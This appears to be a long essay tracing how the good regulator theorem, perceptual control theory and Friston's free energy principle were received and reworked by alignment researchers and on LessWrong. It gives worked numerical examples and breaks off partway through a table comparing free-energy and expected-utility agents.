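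Wentworth split the information into two rounds to draw conclusions about the regulator's internal structure. The regulator receives X, stores something about it in a memory M, and only later receives Y, which determines its task. Storage takes resources, so M should hold as little as possible without making any later decision worse.

For example, suppose a gardener looks at the evening sky and writes one letter on a slate for an assistant, who will find out later which job to decide about. There are four kinds of sky: two mean an 80% chance of rain, one means 40% and one means 10%. If the only possible job is covering the seedlings, which is worth doing when the chance of rain is above 50%, two different letters are enough. If the job could be either that or bringing in the hay, which is worth doing above 20%, the gardener needs three, because the 40% and 10% skies call for different decisions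 about the hay. The two 80% skies can still share a letter because the sky affects both jobs only through rain, so each letter now stands for a different posterior probability of rain.

Wentworth's proof has the same two halves. It first shows that when two observations give the same posterior, the same plan is best for both in any given task, so the smallest sufficient memory stores them identically. It then shows that when the posteriors differ, at least one task requires different responses, so the memory must distinguish the observations. Each value of M therefore corresponds to exactly one posterior.

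All the assumptions matter:

- **Variety of tasks.** For any two posteriors that can arise, some possible task must have a different best response. With only the seedlings to think about, the gardener could treat the 40% and 10% skies alike.
- **Delay.** If the gardener knew the job from the start, he could just write "yes" or "no".
- **Costly memory.** With unlimited storage he could leave a photograph of the sky. It would contain everything relevant, but nobody would have had to work out a probability before the job came up.
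- **Optimal decisions.** The proof covers perfect regulators with minimal memories. It gives no estimate of how close to the posterior a merely good system has to come.

The last two make it hard to apply the result to neural networks, which are neither optimal nor minimal. The proof therefore doesn't support one commenter's conclusion that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments, though that conclusion may well be true.

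Alignment researchers used the repair. In September 2021 Wentworth proposed a research programme on "selection theorems", results about the internal structure an agent must have if training or evolution has selected it for doing well. About 25 later posts link to his repair, the most recent from December 2025. This puts the repair at the fourth step on the scale of uptake, a result that researchers derived and then worked with. It is harder to say how much of it came from Ashby. The question came from cybernetics, but the two-round proof doesn't use the 1970 lemma about mixed responses, and its main ideas are expected utility and Bayesian probability, which alignment researchers already had.

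### Explaining the theorem and extending it

The original proof still lacked a readable account in November 2024, when Alfred Harwood wrote one during a fellowship in agent foundations. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes the 1970 paper as hard to read and its notation as non-standard, and gives a proof that anyone who knows basic probability can follow. Harwood thought the theorem was a neat result about random variables and entropy, but that on its own it showed little about models.

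Two months later he extended it. Wentworth had proved his imperfect-knowledge version for expected utility but wasn't sure it held for minimum entropy. In an expected-utility problem, the best response to each observation doesn't depend on the responses to the others. When minimizing entropy, it can. For example, if a greenhouse is held at 15 degrees on half of all days and at 25 on the rest, its temperature has zero entropy on any given day but 1 bit overall.

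*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) gets around this by holding the rest of the regulator's policy fixed and varying its response to one observation. If the regulator takes one action with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions that each action would produce alone. The entropy of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, and it is strictly above that average if the parts differ. The lowest entropy must therefore be at q = 0 or q = 1, unless both actions produce the same distribution. So the best regulator again doesn't need randomness, and if it has no unnecessary complexity, it responds the same way to any two observations with the same posterior. Harwood stressed that the result concerns the regulator's behaviour and doesn't establish what is inside it.

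A commenter asked for a practical example of a system the theorem applies to. The theorem's set-up includes neither time nor a target value, and the regulator never senses the outcome. A room thermostat does sense the outcome and keeps the room at the set temperature without modelling anything, a point people on LessWrong had argued about since 2009. Harwood replied that the set-up was a toy model and that he expected it to be useless for most practical control problems, but he cared about it because reducing entropy is part of optimising. A thermostat that let the room vary evenly between −25 and 75 degrees would achieve an average of 25, but nobody would want it because the temperature would vary too much.

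His answer is fair but limited, and the objection shows how far this work has moved from the control loops that cybernetics began with. Control theory has a related result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for feedback controllers in the 1970s. *The Internal Model Principle*, written during a fellowship at the research group Dovetail, explains that result as a first step towards asking whether it is a selection theorem too. Another reconstruction of the good regulator theorem, *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), replaces entropy with compressibility, so that regulation counts as good if a short program could reproduce the record of outcomes.

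### A version in which the observer supplies the model

Researchers in artificial life, who build and simulate lifelike systems, had a different reason to doubt the theorem: many of their simple robots and simulated creatures do their jobs with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the claim that every good regulator has a model but change what having a model means. They credit the blog posts by Baez and Wentworth with pointing out that the original proof doesn't support its title.

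Their definition of regulation includes time and feedback. An agent and its environment each have a state, and some combinations of the two states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside.

A thermostat switches its heater off when it reads 21 degrees and on when it reads 18. The room warms by one degree per step with the heater on and cools by one degree per step with it off. If the room starts at 18 degrees with the heater on, it will always be at 18, 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and at 19, 20 or 21 when it is off. An observer can interpret the "on" and "off" states as beliefs that the temperature is in the corresponding set. These beliefs change consistently as readings come in. They may lose information, but they never rule out the true temperature. Virgo and colleagues prove that such an interpretation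 exists for every good regulator in their sense.

Such a model exists even for a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and the paper calls a model like this trivial. Its example of the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The paper declines to draw Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer should always begin by building a model.

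This version covers far more systems than the original, including thermostats, and its proof is short. But the observer must already know how the agent and the environment interact to write down the agent's beliefs. Someone who hopes to learn what an AI system knows about the world by examining it needs to work in the opposite direction, from the system to its beliefs about the world.

### World models in capable agents

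Two papers from Google DeepMind come closer to what alignment researchers wanted. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

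The theorem applies to environments that can be described as a network of causes. Suppose an agent is told about each change and makes nearly the best decision, whichever variable has changed. Then anyone who observes its decisions across enough changes can reconstruct the network approximately, or exactly if the agent is optimal. This requirement is strong, because the agent must cope with changes to every variable. The proof does not cover tasks in which the agent's actions alter the environment, although Richens and Everitt expected that it could be extended to them.

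*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) did include such tasks. Its agent moves around a finite environment and pursues goals with many steps. The proof shows how to infer probabilities from the choices an agent makes. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.7, and we want to find that number from the robot's behaviour alone. We set the robot a goal it can meet in either of two ways: over ten presses, the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. The robot's first move commits it to one of them.

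The chance of at most 6 openings is 0.35, and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62. A perfect agent will therefore bet on "more than r" when r is 6 and switch to "at most r" when r is 7. From the switching point alone we can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more presses would narrow the range. Repeating this for every state and action gives a complete model of how the environment responds. If p is a true probability and p̂ is the estimate, then

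|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of sub-goals in the longest goals the agent can handle and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. With p = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate, one-step goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover a model from the behaviour of such an agent, even an optimal one. Similarly, the regulator of the cellar door has a task that never changes, so nobody can infer anything about the weather from its constant response. Long and varied goals play the same role in this theorem as varied tasks do in Wentworth's proof.

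They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Both DeepMind papers discuss the good regulator theorem under its own heading and cite Conant and Ashby along with Wentworth's forum post, which repaired the theorem. Both are critical of the theorem, and neither bases its own proof on Ashby's. Richens and Everitt write that "some imagination is needed" to get the popular lesson from the actual theorem, and they offer their own result as a more precise, causal version. The 2025 paper rejects a deterministic policy as evidence of a model, because the policy could be constant.

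Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents and use them to make AI safer. Several proposals for safe AI depend on checking plans against an accurate world model, which people may not be able to build as fast as AI systems improve. If capable agents already contain such models, the extracted models would get better as the agents did. However, the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses a model to plan or that the model is in a separate part of the system where an engineer could find it.

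Other researchers soon removed some of the restrictions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required only good average performance and presented the work as a selection theorem in Wentworth's sense. Control theorists had known since the 1970s that a posterior over hidden states is enough for optimal control, and Nayebi set out to show when something like it is necessary. That depends on the tasks, since no theorem can show that an agent must track a distinction that its goals never test.

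The people involved have also started to overlap. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Cifuentes's work at Dovetail. It also supported work on *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026), whose acknowledgements include both Martin Biehl, from the artificial-life paper, and Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations.

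One criticism from within this group is that the goals in the DeepMind proof are unnatural. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that these goals amount to modelling the environment's probabilities one at a time. For example, an agent that can win bets about how often a door opens is more or less required to know how likely the door is to open.

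They asked instead how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment when the agent is perfect at one ordinary task, maximising a single reward. If all environments are equally likely beforehand, the answer is exactly n log₂ m bits, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. For an environment the size of DeepMind's test case, with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. Fully describing that environment takes 1,900 independent probabilities, so an agent can be perfect at one task while its behaviour reveals very little about its environment.

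## Perceptual control theory on LessWrong, 2009 to the present

William Powers, an engineer who moved into psychology in the 1960s, built a whole psychology on feedback, which Conant and Ashby mostly left out of their theorem. He set out perceptual control theory (PCT) in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, whose title sums up the theory. His opponents were the behaviourists, who explained what animals do as responses to stimuli.

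### One loop in numbers

In the simplest loop, a controller senses one quantity and pushes on it:

p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

For a heated room, p is the temperature that the thermostat senses, d is the temperature the room would have without heating, and o is the number of degrees the heater adds. The reference value r is the setting on the dial. G is the gain, the number of degrees of heating that each degree of error calls for. Putting one equation into the other gives p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G). With a setting of 20 and a gain of 100, the loop settles at these values:

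| Temperature without heating (d) | Temperature sensed (p) | Heating (o) |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 19.9 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| −10 | 19.7 | 29.7 |

When the outdoor temperature changes by 20 degrees, the room temperature changes by 0.2. The heater cancels almost all of the weather's effect on the room, although nothing in the loop measures the outdoor temperature.

This is a problem for anyone who studies behaviour by applying a stimulus and recording the response. The temperature the thermostat senses hardly varies, but its output varies a lot with d, which it can't sense. The output can also change when nothing outside has changed. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 25 when d is 10, the heating rises from 9.9 degrees to 14.9.

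The equations don't show how the loop reaches those values. If the heater jumped straight to 100 times the error, it would go from 0 to 1,000 degrees of heating and then to −99,000. If it moved 1% of the way toward that value at each step, it would go from 0 to 10 to 9.9 and stay there. So a person or evolution has to tune the loop, and this requirement became a point of dispute on LessWrong.

### Loops that set targets for other loops

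Powers claimed more broadly that brains consist of such loops, stacked so that a higher loop's output is the reference value for a loop below it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, used driving as an example in *Book Review: Behavior – The Control Of Perception* (2017). One loop keeps his car at a set distance from the car in front. A higher loop, which controls the risk of an accident, sets a longer distance when the road is icy. The distance loop in turn sets reference values for the muscles that work the accelerator.

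Powers proposed nine levels. The examples here are mostly Alexander's.

| Level | What the loop controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Muscle tension | The leg on the accelerator |
| 2 | Direction of movement | The foot moving down |
| 3 | Position | A cat ready to pounce |
| 4 and 5 | Sequences | Walking, or playing a tune |
| 6 | Relationships | Distance from the car in front |
| 7 | Programs | Driving |
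| 8 | Principles | Avoiding greed |
| 9 | Systems | Communism |

Alexander found the lower levels convincing, partly because Powers used them to explain tremors. A badly tuned control loop oscillates, and higher loops should oscillate more slowly. Powers matched muscle spasms of about ten cycles a second to the first level, Parkinsonian tremor of about three cycles a second to the second level, and the slow overshooting of some patients who reach for an object to the third. Behaviourism gave no reason to expect brain damage to cause tremors. Alexander noted that the anatomy fits less well, because Powers located the second level in the brainstem, while the damage that causes Parkinsonian tremor is usually elsewhere.

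Powers proposed the Test for the Controlled Variable for finding out what a person or animal is controlling. The experimenter guesses the variable, pushes on it, and compares how far it moves with how far it would move if nothing resisted. Suppose opening a window would cool an unheated room by 10 degrees but cools the room with the thermostat by only 0.1. Something is controlling that room's temperature. If the experimenter moves the sofa and it stays moved, nothing is controlling the sofa's position. The test also works when the controller is weak, because a loop with a gain of 1 instead of 100 would still cancel half of every push.

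### Whether a thermostat contains a model

Richard Kennaway brought PCT to LessWrong in 2009. He had come across Powers's book in the mid-1990s and used its principles to simulate a walking robot. The six-legged version ran on 44 control loops, each with an output proportional to its error. The robot crossed rough ground, held its course against a simulated wind it could not sense, and found food by comparing the scent at its two antennae. It had no information about the ground ahead, though people who watched it thought it was planning a route around the hills.

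Kennaway couldn't reconcile this with early LessWrong posts, which presented Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence, as the basis of all successful action. A thermostat succeeds without probabilities, predictions or memory. In a second post, he argued that it also has no model of its surroundings. He accepted that a controller can contain a model, and that parts of the brain might, but denied that control requires one.

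Much of the argument that followed was about the meaning of "model". Kennaway used the word as control engineers do, to say that some of a system's internal signals stand for things outside it and are related to one another as those things are. SilasBarta, his most persistent critic, proposed that a controller has a model of its environment whenever the two share mutual information, meaning that knowing the state of one makes the other easier to describe.

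The two definitions give different results for the thermostat described earlier, which switches the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 21. It passes through six combinations of switch and temperature equally often. Someone who knows only this has 1.92 bits of uncertainty about the temperature, and learning whether the heater is on removes a third of a bit. The thermostat therefore has a model under SilasBarta's definition, though a poor one, but not under Kennaway's, because a single switch has no parts whose relations could match relations in the room.

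Kennaway's best reply was that a thermometer shares plenty of information with the room but controls nothing. A thermostat succeeds because of its rule, which turns the heat on below one temperature and off above another, and that rule doesn't represent anything. Several critics answered that the designer needed a model to choose the rule. Kennaway agreed, but said that only the designer had the model. He compared this with evolution, which shapes an animal through a process quite unlike the way the animal itself works.

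A more careful objection came from a commenter who compared simple controllers with ideal Bayesian ones. If the system is linear, the noise follows a bell curve and the penalty for an error grows with its square, the best Bayesian controller and a suitable linear controller produce identical outputs. The linear controller must then be doing all the information processing that matters. On this view, a controller's design reflects an implicit assumption that the problem is one for which that controller would be the best choice, and this assumption has checkable consequences. For example, if a heating loop corrects its error at 2 degrees per hour for each degree of error, and the setting rises steadily by 1 degree an hour, the room will trail half a degree behind the setting, as would be expected if the design implicitly assumed a constant setting.

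The same commenter noticed that one controller can be the best for several different problems. So an observer can't infer the controller's implicit beliefs without assuming a goal, or its goal without assuming some beliefs. Alignment researchers who try to infer people's values from their behaviour face the same ambiguity.

Kennaway was right that a thermostat has no model. Mutual information is too weak a standard for having one, since almost anything in contact with its surroundings meets it, and anyone trying to read an AI system's plans from its internals needs the system to contain a model in Kennaway's sense. Wentworth's later repair of the good regulator theorem is consistent with this, because it requires a variety of tasks that a thermostat never faces. But Kennaway was wrong to call "implicit model" an empty phrase, because the concept can be used to predict where a controller will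 fail.

His argument was weaker when applied to people. He described how a fielder can catch a ball by moving so that its direction stays constant, without predicting where it will land. A commenter asked about a fielder who stops running when he sees that he won't reach the ball. Others pointed to evidence that the brain uses predictive circuits to track moving objects and control movement.

The debate hardly touched on AI because LessWrong had temporarily banned the subject. Kennaway ended his first post by asking whether Bayesian reasoning was needed to build an AI, although the ban was still in force. He later wrote that building one was not his mission. Yet two of the exercises he set his readers were about problems that alignment researchers now study. In one, a health service tells doctors never to have a waiting list longer than four weeks. Patients wait as long as before, but can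 no longer book more than four weeks ahead, so the list meets the target. Kennaway said this had happened in Britain.

The other exercise asked how to discover someone's goals if you can't ask them, or wouldn't trust the answer. One reader suggested working backwards from what the person does, then noticed that this assumes they are good at getting what they want. Another suggested offering the person various things and watching how they react. This is close to Powers's Test, which could in principle be applied to an AI system as well as to a person.

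### The tracking experiments

Kennaway's main experimental evidence came from tracking tasks. A mark moves left and right on a screen, and a person uses a mouse to keep it on a fixed target. The mark's position is the sum of the mouse's position and a slowly drifting number that the person never sees, so p = o + d again. The mouse and the hidden drift typically correlate at about −0.99. Kennaway tried the task while writing his post and got −0.987. The mouse's correlation with the mark, which the person can see, is close to zero. He said PCT experiments routinely found correlations above 0.99, in a science where 0.6 counts as high.

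The correlation of −0.99 between mouse and drift is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who holds the mark steady has to move the mouse against the drift, whatever is going on in their head. If the remaining error is unrelated to the drift and its standard deviation is s times the drift's, the correlation is −1/√(1 + s²). A correlation of −0.99 corresponds to an s of about 0.14, so the person has reduced the mark's movement to about a seventh of what it would have been. The correlation measures skill at the task, and a machine that predicted the drift perfectly without ever looking at the mark would score −1.

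The near-zero correlation is more informative. It counts against a simple stimulus-response account, in which the mark's position would determine the hand's position. It also counts against the simplest control loop, o = G(r − p) with a fixed target, because the output would depend only on the perception and the two would be perfectly correlated. A better candidate is a controller whose output keeps changing as long as there is an error. The error then determines how fast the hand moves instead of where it is, and over a long session the hand's position and the error are almost uncorrelated.

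Kennaway also described a program that fitted a control model to one person's tracking with about three numbers. The model reproduced that person's movements closely. The fitted numbers distinguished one person from another and were almost the same when someone repeated the task many years later. This stability is better evidence than a high correlation, because the task doesn't force the numbers to stay the same.

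In 1986, Richard Marken, a psychologist who worked on Powers's theory, showed that two levels of loops with a few parameters could roughly reproduce trained people's coordinated movements. He claimed only that two levels were sufficient to produce the behaviour, not that people must have them. As a further test, he proposed that people should react more slowly when something disturbs a higher-level variable.

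Another paper by Marken did the theory more harm on LessWrong. A member called orthonormal pointed out that Marken had fitted a model with four free parameters to four data points. A flexible model with that many parameters can match almost any four points, so the good fit was no evidence for PCT. Orthonormal thought control loops were a plausible account of movement but asked for an experiment that found one in a mental task. A reader who went through the 1986 study defended it as sound and interesting, but that study was also about movement.

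### Explaining complex behaviour

SilasBarta had asked for much the same thing. He wanted to know how PCT would explain a person looking for a mate, including what the reference value is, how the brain turns sights and sounds into something it can compare with that value, and what the output is. Kennaway answered that the reference is having a mate, and that the person perceives that they don't have one and takes whatever steps seem appropriate. SilasBarta said that this only restated the problem in new words. He added that Newton's laws don't solve the motion of many bodies in general either, but they let you calculate any particular case.

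Kennaway thought this was asking too much too soon. He argued that whoever first proposed that people think with neurons could not have explained courtship, and would have been mistaken to start there. The comparison is a fair defence of further research on tracking, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the theory now. Kennaway himself suggested that an answer might take 50 years.

PJ Eby, a self-help writer who posted as pjeby, made bolder claims for PCT's higher levels. When SilasBarta asked what PCT ruled out, Eby replied that the full theory was Turing-complete, meaning that its loops could carry out any computation, and asked what it was supposed to rule out. SilasBarta accepted the premise but objected that people could also be described as Turing machines with long tapes of ones and zeros, that this wouldn't help anyone understand behaviour, and that finding the right ones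 and zeros would be harder than the original problem.

This objection is sound against PCT as a general scheme for describing behaviour, but it doesn't apply to a claim that a particular person is controlling a particular variable, because, as Eby said, the Test can show such a claim to be false. Expected utility theory can also be made to fit any behaviour, and alignment researchers used it anyway. But they mostly used it to work out what a machine with a given goal would do, whereas defenders of PCT claimed to explain what people actually do.

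Eby did offer one prediction, that higher loops work over longer periods than lower ones. He thought this explained why people cured of one bad habit by hypnosis take a while to develop another. A reader looked up this effect, called symptom substitution, and found an article arguing that researchers had found no evidence for it. Eby replied that the article was about Freud's version of the idea. The predicted timing agrees with Marken's proposed test and with ordinary engineering practice, where inner loops have to be faster than the loops that direct them, but it does not specify which variables the higher loops control.

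SilasBarta worked through two of Powers's articles in Byte magazine, rebuilt the models in simulation software, and said that PCT looked scientific for low-level systems. He doubted its account of higher-level systems, where he thought its defenders drew their conclusions from common sense and added the terminology afterwards.

### The self-help connection

Many LessWrong readers met PCT through Eby's advice on procrastination, which Kaj Sotala summarised in *On the topic of: Control theory*. Eby argued that people stop using productivity techniques that work because other loops in the brain register success as an error and counteract it. He also argued that people who failed at something important could once have lost their place in the tribe, so the brain learned to avoid trying. Sotala found this potentially life-changing but admitted that Eby gave few references and no peer-reviewed experiments.

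The theory was least testable in this form. SilasBarta complained that if a technique worked, it was said to have reset the right control loops, and if it failed, other loops were said to have counteracted it.

The way PCT was presented also put some readers off. A reader called djcb objected that the document behind Sotala's post, written by Eby rather than Powers, ended with a sales pitch for books and workshops. Djcb did find Kennaway's post on control systems interesting. Yudkowsky said he could not get through more than a paragraph of Eby's writing, partly because of it "sounding like a sales pitch", though he said the content might also be a reason. He asked somebody to define PCT on the site's wiki, because the first ten Google results for the abbreviation were about other things.

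One commenter wanted controlled trials before anyone promoted such advice on LessWrong. Another pointed out that many of Yudkowsky's best-known essays had no controlled studies behind them either. The standard was applied unevenly, and PCT probably lost some readers because of its associations. But the objections that still stand are about its content, and they came from people who had read about it.

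### Later introductions and the turn to free energy

In 2015, LessWrong member Vaniver published a calmer introduction to the theory than the 2009 threads had offered. Its three posts began with control theory in general, went on to Powers's book, and ended with implications for AI. They gave readers who had found the earlier threads confusing a clear account by someone with no stake in promoting the theory.

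Alexander reached a much larger audience with his *Book Review* two years later. He had put off reading Powers until he noticed on a drive that everything he was doing fitted the theory. He thought it improved greatly on behaviourism and explained movement well. To test the higher levels, he imagined hiding Lenin's pen and paper to see whether Lenin was controlling for communism. If Lenin found another way to promote communism, the theory would pass. If he became a rock star instead, a defender could say he had been controlling for social status. Alexander concluded that nobody could prove or disprove the higher levels.

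His example shows how easily a defender could escape refutation, but the experimenter would still have learned from the Test that one of the two possible goals, communism and status, was much less likely than before. PCT has no way to list the possible goals in advance. For an abstract goal, an experimenter also has to decide what would count as making up for the loss.

Powers's account of reward bears more directly on AI. In PCT, something is rewarding if it reduces an error. Alexander gives the example of a rat whose reference value is 10 ml of sugar water a day. The rat will work for the first 10 ml and then lose interest, whereas behaviourists had treated the sugar water as rewarding in itself. RL dropped this kind of limit, but a designer can restore it without Powers's theory.

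Two of Alexander's readers, srconstantin and jimrandomh, argued about whether PCT could do anything that RL couldn't. According to srconstantin, an RL system can learn to do whatever a control system does. In reply, jimrandomh said that an RL system has to let a gauge go out of range at least once to learn that this is bad, while a control system can keep an unlabelled gauge in the middle from the start. This would be an advantage where a single mistake is disastrous, but only if someone has built in the right reference value, and an RL designer with the same knowledge could build in a penalty.

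By 2019 Alexander was treating PCT as another form of a better-known theory, Karl Friston's free energy principle, in which living things act to close the gap between their expectations and what they sense. In *Translating Predictive Coding Into Perceptual Control* (2019), he wrote that a magazine's summary of the principle was "clearly just perceptual control theory". In the discussion of a related post, *Predictive Processing And Perceptual Control*, a reader preferred Powers's version. The reader argued that an agent that only wants to avoid surprise would be better off dead, because it would then receive no sensory data, while an agent that wants to keep its body in balance would not make that mistake.

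PCT was certainly debated on LessWrong. Vaniver's last post and the exchange about RL went a little further by trying to apply its concepts to AI, but neither produced a method. LessWrong's reference page, *Perceptual Control Theory*, repeats the criticism that PCT does little to narrow what kinds of mind are possible. One of the page's editors was sure there had been much more discussion in recent years, but another searched the site and found only passing mentions. The second editor described the posts filed under PCT as mostly introductions and said the more recent discussion was about free energy.

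## The free energy principle: hard to read, then judged to be empty

Scott Alexander came to regard perceptual control theory as another form of the free energy principle, but the free energy principle had a far more famous author. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, invented large parts of modern brain imaging and was the most-cited living neuroscientist, as Alexander noted in *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018). If low prestige were the main obstacle for outside theories, this one should have done well. Several people in alignment research tried to understand it, but most ended up either confused or convinced that it had little to offer them.

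### What free energy measures

Friston's theory starts from a standard problem in statistics. An agent observes something, o, and needs to work out the hidden state of the world, s, that caused it. The agent has a model, which gives the probability of each state in advance, p(s), and the probability of each observation in each state, p(o|s). Bayes' theorem turns these into the correct belief, p(s|o), but the calculation involves a sum over every possible state, and there are usually far too many. So the agent holds an approximate belief, q(s), and improves it by lowering a quantity called variational free energy:

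F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s|o)) − ln p(o)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) weighted by q. It measures how far the agent's belief is from the correct one, and is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. The other term, −ln p(o), is the surprisal, which is large when the model assigns the observation a low probability. Since the divergence is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprisal, which is why summaries of the theory call free energy a bound on surprise.

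The formula still contains p(s|o), which the agent can't calculate. But F has an equivalent form that uses only the agent's model and its present belief:

F = KL(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − average over q of ln p(o|s)

Suppose a lizard's model gives an 80% chance that it is in the sun. In the sun it feels warm 90% of the time, and in the shade 20% of the time. It now feels cold.

| What the lizard does | Belief that it is in the sun | Divergence | Surprisal | Free energy |
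|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels cold and keeps its old belief | 80% | 0.46 | 1.43 | 1.89 |
| Corrects its belief | 33% | 0 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Moves, feels warm and corrects its belief again | 95% | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

(The units are nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.) The lizard can remove the divergence by changing its mind, but the surprisal remains. It can lower the surprisal only by moving, so that it senses what its model expected. This is how the theory explains action. The 80% is a forecast of where the lizard will be, and because the lizard moves to make the forecast come true, it is also a preference.

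The free energy principle is very general. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) summarises it as a principle of least surprisal for any system with a certain kind of boundary between inside and outside. On this view, an observer can model any separate thing as if it were inferring the causes of what it senses. The principle does not specify how the thing does this or whether it plans.

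Active inference adds a way of choosing. For each possible plan, the agent predicts what it would observe and calculates an expected free energy, which researchers often write as:

G(plan) = KL(q(o|plan) ‖ p*(o)) + ambiguity

Here q(o|plan) is the distribution of observations the agent predicts, and p*(o) is the distribution it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would be even if the hidden state were known. The agent picks the plan with the lowest G, so it seeks outcomes it prefers and avoids situations in which it could learn little from its observations.

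Papers and forum posts often treat the free energy principle and active inference as the same thing. Roman Leventov, who defended both on LessWrong, pointed out that the principle is only about beliefs concerning the present, while active inference also needs beliefs about the future and a rule for selecting actions. He was not convinced by the published arguments for getting from the principle to active inference. A criticism of the principle may therefore not apply to active inference, and evidence for active inference may not support the principle.

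### Confusion at MIRI and on LessWrong

Friston's papers were notoriously hard to read. Alexander quotes an account from the journal Neuropsychoanalysis in which fifteen brain-imaging researchers at Columbia University spent an hour and a half on one paper. The group included three statisticians and several physicists, but still couldn't follow it.

In March 2017 Eli Sennesh, who had been studying the free-energy literature for about a year, presented some of it at MIRI. Sennesh reported a year later that everyone there had been "exactly as confused as Scott is". It's unclear from the remark what confused them, but it probably wasn't a general difficulty with mathematics, since MIRI's researchers worked on mathematical theories of agents.

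Alexander was confused partly about which theory he was reading, and he ended the post by asking for help. He had found free energy used as a term in approximate Bayesian calculations, as the basis for a claim that reducing uncertainty is the only human motive, and as a formal description of how bodies keep themselves in a livable state.

The most detailed complaint came from a reader called jamii, who had questioned Friston after a guest lecture and then spent several days on the papers. Jamii chose a concrete textbook problem to work on, the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler has to find out which of several slot machines pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. Jamii found that few of the papers had worked examples. Those that did often skipped steps and used inconsistent notation, and Friston did not seem to have released the code for his game-playing programs.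 Nobody appeared to have used the theory to solve a new problem, or even an easy old one. Jamii was inclined to think that the theory was empty, but offered to look again if someone posted a working program for a standard problem.

The free energy principle was hard to read and seemed empty, and these two explanations for its low uptake are hard to separate. Bad notation kept jamii from checking whether the theory worked, and without a working example, the notation seemed to hide a lack of content. A program for the bandit problem would have addressed both complaints.

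Sennesh largely agreed with the description but not with the verdict. Sennesh saw the principle as more like a language for writing models than a model, and thought almost any program that does approximate Bayesian inference and has some action variables implements it in some way. Knowing the grammar of a programming language doesn't explain how a particular game works, but it is a big advance for someone who had never heard of programming. Sennesh also thought one of Friston's demonstrations was "downright cheating". In it, a simulated car learned a route up a hill by experiencing it. The learning was then switched off, so the car could reduce its free energy only by driving the route it had come to expect. The car's goal therefore came from its training, and minimising free energy only carried it out.

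The best-known puzzle about the theory raises the same issue. An agent that wants to avoid surprise could apparently sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston answered that it would eventually get hungry or thirsty, which are surprising states for a living thing. Alexander replied that this describes creatures who would rather stay in bed and get up grudgingly to stay alive, and people aren't like that. Sennesh gave a better answer, that surprisal is relative to the agent's model, and evolution has given animals a model in which a well-fed, active body is normal. A hungry animal in a dark room is therefore already in a surprising state.

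That answer works, including for the lizard, which would leave a cold dark room as soon as it could. But it works by putting everything the animal wants into its model in advance. Minimising surprise then doesn't explain what the animal wants, which is what Alexander had hoped to learn.

### Turning preferences into probabilities

Alexander had also asked how a probability distribution could represent a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered in one line:

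P(w) ∝ exp(U(w))

The probability of a possible world is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. Each extra paperclip then multiplies a world's probability by the same factor, perhaps 1.1 for an agent that likes paperclips a little and 2 for one that likes them a lot. Christiano added that AI researchers already used a similar formula to infer people's goals from their behaviour, and that the same algorithms can be used for both inference and planning. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, wrote that she finally understood what active inference was about.

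Christiano also claimed that maximising the expected logarithm of P is exactly the same as maximising expected utility. This is correct, because ln P(w) is U(w) minus a constant. But an agent that minimises free energy does something slightly different, as a reader called vV_Vv pointed out with a small example. It has two outcomes: outcome 0, with a utility of 0.001, and outcome 1, with a utility of 0. Action A leads to outcome 0 with probability 0.99, and action B with probability 0.5.

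Let Q be the distribution of outcomes that an action produces. A free-energy agent that observes the outcome directly, so that there is no ambiguity, picks the action whose Q is closest to P, and

KL(Q ‖ P) = −(expected utility) − (entropy of Q) + a constant

| | Action A | Action B | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.00099 | 0.0005 | A |
| Expected value of ln P | −0.69266 | −0.69315 | A |
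| KL(Q ‖ P) | 0.637 | 0.000 | B |

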